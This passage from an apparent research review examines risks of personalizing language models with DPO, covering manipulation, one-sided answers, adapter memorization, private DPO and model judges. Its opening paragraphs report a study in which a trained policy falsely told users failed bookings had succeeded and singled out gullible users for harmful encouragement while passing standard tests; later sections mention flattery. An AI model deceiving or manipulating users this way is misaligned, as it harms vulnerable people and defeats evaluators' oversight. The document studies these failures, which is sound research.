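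The closest experiment to DPO on a user's reactions is by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, without a reward model. In each round, the policy talked to users simulated by another language model, and the researchers trained it on the resulting ratings. Within a few rounds, it was telling users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed.

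In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the users gullible enough to reward harmful encouragement. The policy learned to recognize these users from hints in their background, encouraged their harmful wishes, and behaved well with everyone else. Its scores on standard sycophancy and toxicity tests were often no worse than before training. Adding safety data during training did little to stop the behaviour.

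That policy had to work out who was gullible. This would be easier for a policy with a user embedding, which gets the user's identity as an input. But one round of DPO on recorded pairs explores much less than repeated rounds with fresh feedback, and the simulated users rewarded manipulation more reliably than most people would. The risk is greatest for a system that keeps collecting choices and retraining.

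### One-sided answers

A policy can also leave out things the user would have wanted to know. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for advice on 100 open-ended questions for each of 50 personas, with and without a user profile. They compared the options in each answer with a list of options useful to that persona. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87.4% of the useful options without the profile and 34.2% with it, and the share also fell sharply for every other model. A language model wrote the lists, though human checkers agreed with about 84% of them.

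The same profiles lowered accuracy by up to 4.3% on maths, common-sense and general-knowledge questions whose answers don't depend on who is asking. Telling the models to first consider whether the personal information was relevant almost eliminated needless mentions of it, but GPT-5.4-mini's share of useful options rose only from 39.1% to 45.4%. Without personal information, the share was 86.5%.

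These models had information about the user in their prompts but had not been trained on the user's choices. Training on those choices could narrow the answers further, because a small β makes a policy concentrate on the kind of answer the user picks most often. Someone who picks vegetarian recipes 80% of the time might rarely be offered anything else.

### What an adapter remembers

Anyone who obtains a private adapter may be able to recover some of its training data. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how much data an adapter can store. They trained adapters on sequences of random tokens, which a model can predict only by memorizing them, and counted how many bits shorter the sequences became when the adapted model compressed them. LoRA adapters on a small model stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, while soft prompts stored 0.19. Among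 the LoRA variants, adapters on attention layers stored the least, as little as 0.53 bits per parameter on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model.

OPPU's adapters change attention layers and have 4.2 million parameters. At 0.53 to 2 bits per parameter, they could store roughly 280 KB to 1 MB, or 17 to 65 times the 16 KB of headlines that an average LaMP test user supplies. P-DPO's ten soft tokens would hold about 1 KB at the measured rate, and ten cluster weights of 16 bits each can hold at most 20 bytes. The designs that save storage therefore also limit how much can leak.

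Capacity sets an upper limit on how much a model can store, but how much it does store depends on the training method. Tan, Du and Feng hid two-digit secrets in the answers of a training set. Supervised training stored 92% of the secrets' bits. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, stored none, because the policy never generated the secrets and so never earned a reward for them. DPO resembles supervised training here, since it raises the probability of recorded text. This matters most for CoPE, because its chosen responses are the user's own writing. In ordinary preference data, a model wrote both responses, and the private parts are the user's question and choice.

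### What private DPO protects

*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents PrivDPO, a method for protecting a user's choice between two responses, since that choice can reveal their politics or religion. PrivDPO adapts differential privacy so that reversing the choice changes the probability of any result of the training step by a factor of at most e^ε. Consider an attacker who knows the question and both responses, and initially thinks either was equally likely to be picked. With ε = 1, the attacker can become at most 73% sure which one the user picked.

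PrivDPO hides which response a user chose by adding noise along only one direction of the gradient, whereas standard differential privacy adds noise in every direction. Let m be the margin by which the policy favours response A over B, and let g be the gradient of m. The gradient of the DPO loss is (σ(m) − 1)·g if the user chose A and σ(m)·g if the user chose B. The two differ by exactly g, which depends on the texts and not on the choice, so noise along g is enough to hide the choice. PrivDPO adds this noise by randomly rescaling the loss, which keeps the gradient correct on average and avoids handling a separate gradient for each pair.

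A simple unbiased scheme for privacy at ε = 1 records a choice of A as 1 and of B as 0, flips the record 27% of the time, and corrects for the flipping. The training program then receives 1.58 or −0.58 instead of 1 or 0. The errors average out over many pairs, but the remaining error is about 22 times as large with 40 pairs as with 20,000. Jiang and colleagues report no notable loss of quality on models with up to 32 billion parameters, but they were aligning models to pooled preferences, and the noise would affect one person's adapter much more.

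The privacy guarantee also fits personalization poorly. Privacy losses add up over repeated passes through the data, so five passes at ε = 1 give ε = 5, and the attacker can become 99.3% sure of a choice. The guarantee covers one choice at a time, but 40 choices may all express the same taste, which the adapter is meant to learn. It also does not protect the questions, which may be more sensitive than the choices when someone asks a chatbot about an illness.

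### Model judges

Most of the win rates for personalized policies come from a language model that plays the user. Such judges are very consistent, but they can be consistently wrong about a person. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), a judge's four sampled choices on the same prompt all agreed 73% to 79% of the time, and two halves of its choices matched with a reliability of 0.99. Dong and colleagues put the desirable reliability of human survey answers at 0.7 to 0.9.

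Judges do fairly well when everyone can apply the same standard. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader, which looked for wrongful agreement, matched human labels on about 92% of examples. Predicting an individual's taste is harder. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,830 questions about art, lifestyle and society, each with a list of what the asker wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met those wishes and one that deliberately ignored them. Human annotators rated how well the responses met the asker's wishes, giving the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

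Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the judges and reward models, picked the right response 75.94% of the time in its best subject, where guessing would score 50%. It had also written the responses. The models had no information about the user in this test, so the score reflects how far personal wishes overlap with general preferences. The responses also differed in general quality, so a judge could often pick correctly without knowing the user. On the society questions, annotators rated the chosen responses 4.97 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30. Adding the user's raw history made the judgements worse. VPL, after training for the task, scored between 58% and 67%.

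If a judge is right about a user 76% of the time and its errors favour neither side, a true win rate of 60% is measured as 55%, which makes real gains harder to detect. A shared bias is more dangerous because it can show gains that don't exist, and judges are known to favour longer answers. GPT-4o gave FSPO a win rate over the original Llama model about 14 points higher than real people did, though on different questions.

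*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) tries to imitate a particular evaluator by showing the judge that person's past judgements, behaviour in the interface and later explanations. The judge first predicts whether the person would have a preference at all and, if so, which one. This is sensible because a forced choice records a preference even when the person has none.

### What the other tests miss

Synthetic users are perfectly consistent, which makes methods that learn from few examples look better than they are. But that consistency also worsens DPO's tendency to keep widening the margin between preferred and rejected responses, so failures like P-DPO's empty summaries may be rarer with real people.

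The table gives the likely effect of each failure on three common measures. These are expectations from how the measures work, not experimental results.

| Failure | Accuracy on held-out choices | Win rate from a model judge | Text overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers shrink towards nothing | Rises | Falls | Falls |
| Safety or reasoning gets worse | Unchanged | Unchanged on questions of taste | Unchanged |
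| More flattery | May rise | May rise | Unchanged |
| The adapter memorizes the user's phrases | Unchanged | Unchanged | Rises |

Small test samples also make failures harder to detect. If a personalized policy gives no harmful answer to 50 unsafe requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. Lowering that upper bound to 1% takes about 300 requests without a harmful answer for each user's policy.

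### A convincing test

A better study would start with real people who have each made a few dozen choices. The questions for the final comparison should be new ones from other conversations, asked some days later. They would judge answers from several models without knowing which was which:

- the policy fitted to them
- a policy with the same pooled DPO training and no personal data
- that pooled policy with the person's stated preferences in its prompt
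- the policy fitted to another participant

The prompted model needs the pooled training too, which the prompted baselines in FSPO's tests and in *PRISM-X* lacked.

The last model on the list, another user's policy, allows a swap test. Two users, Anna and Ben, each compare both of their policies on the same questions. If each prefers their own half the time, the training has learned nothing personal, however far both policies beat the base model. If both prefer Anna's, hers is the better policy. Only a tendency for each to prefer their own shows that the training captured something about them. Augenstein and colleagues ran a version of this test by generating adapters from other users' examples, but they scored it by text overlap. *PRISM-X* could have run the test by adding only a fifth model.

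The 780 or so comparisons needed to detect a 55% preference have to be independent, and one person's answers aren't. If each participant makes ten comparisons and the correlation between a participant's answers is 0.1, the number needed grows 1.9 times, to about 1,500 comparisons from 150 people. A study of that size is feasible. For *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) recruited 992 people to ask language models for advice on five consecutive days. They found that several changes in how people related to the models came mainly from repeated exposure rather than personalization. They could tell this only because some participants had used a model that wasn't personalized.

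The same study should run general-ability and safety tests on each participant's policy, including questions in which the user is confidently wrong. It should report the worst results as well as the average. If 20 policies out of 1,000 each drop 20 points on a safety test, the average falls by only 0.4 points. With 400 exam questions per policy, the standard error is about two points, which is small enough to detect a drop as large as the one Dong and colleagues saw in reward models. A developer with a million users can't test every policy this way, but could test a random thousand, plus those whose loss on unrelated text rose the most.
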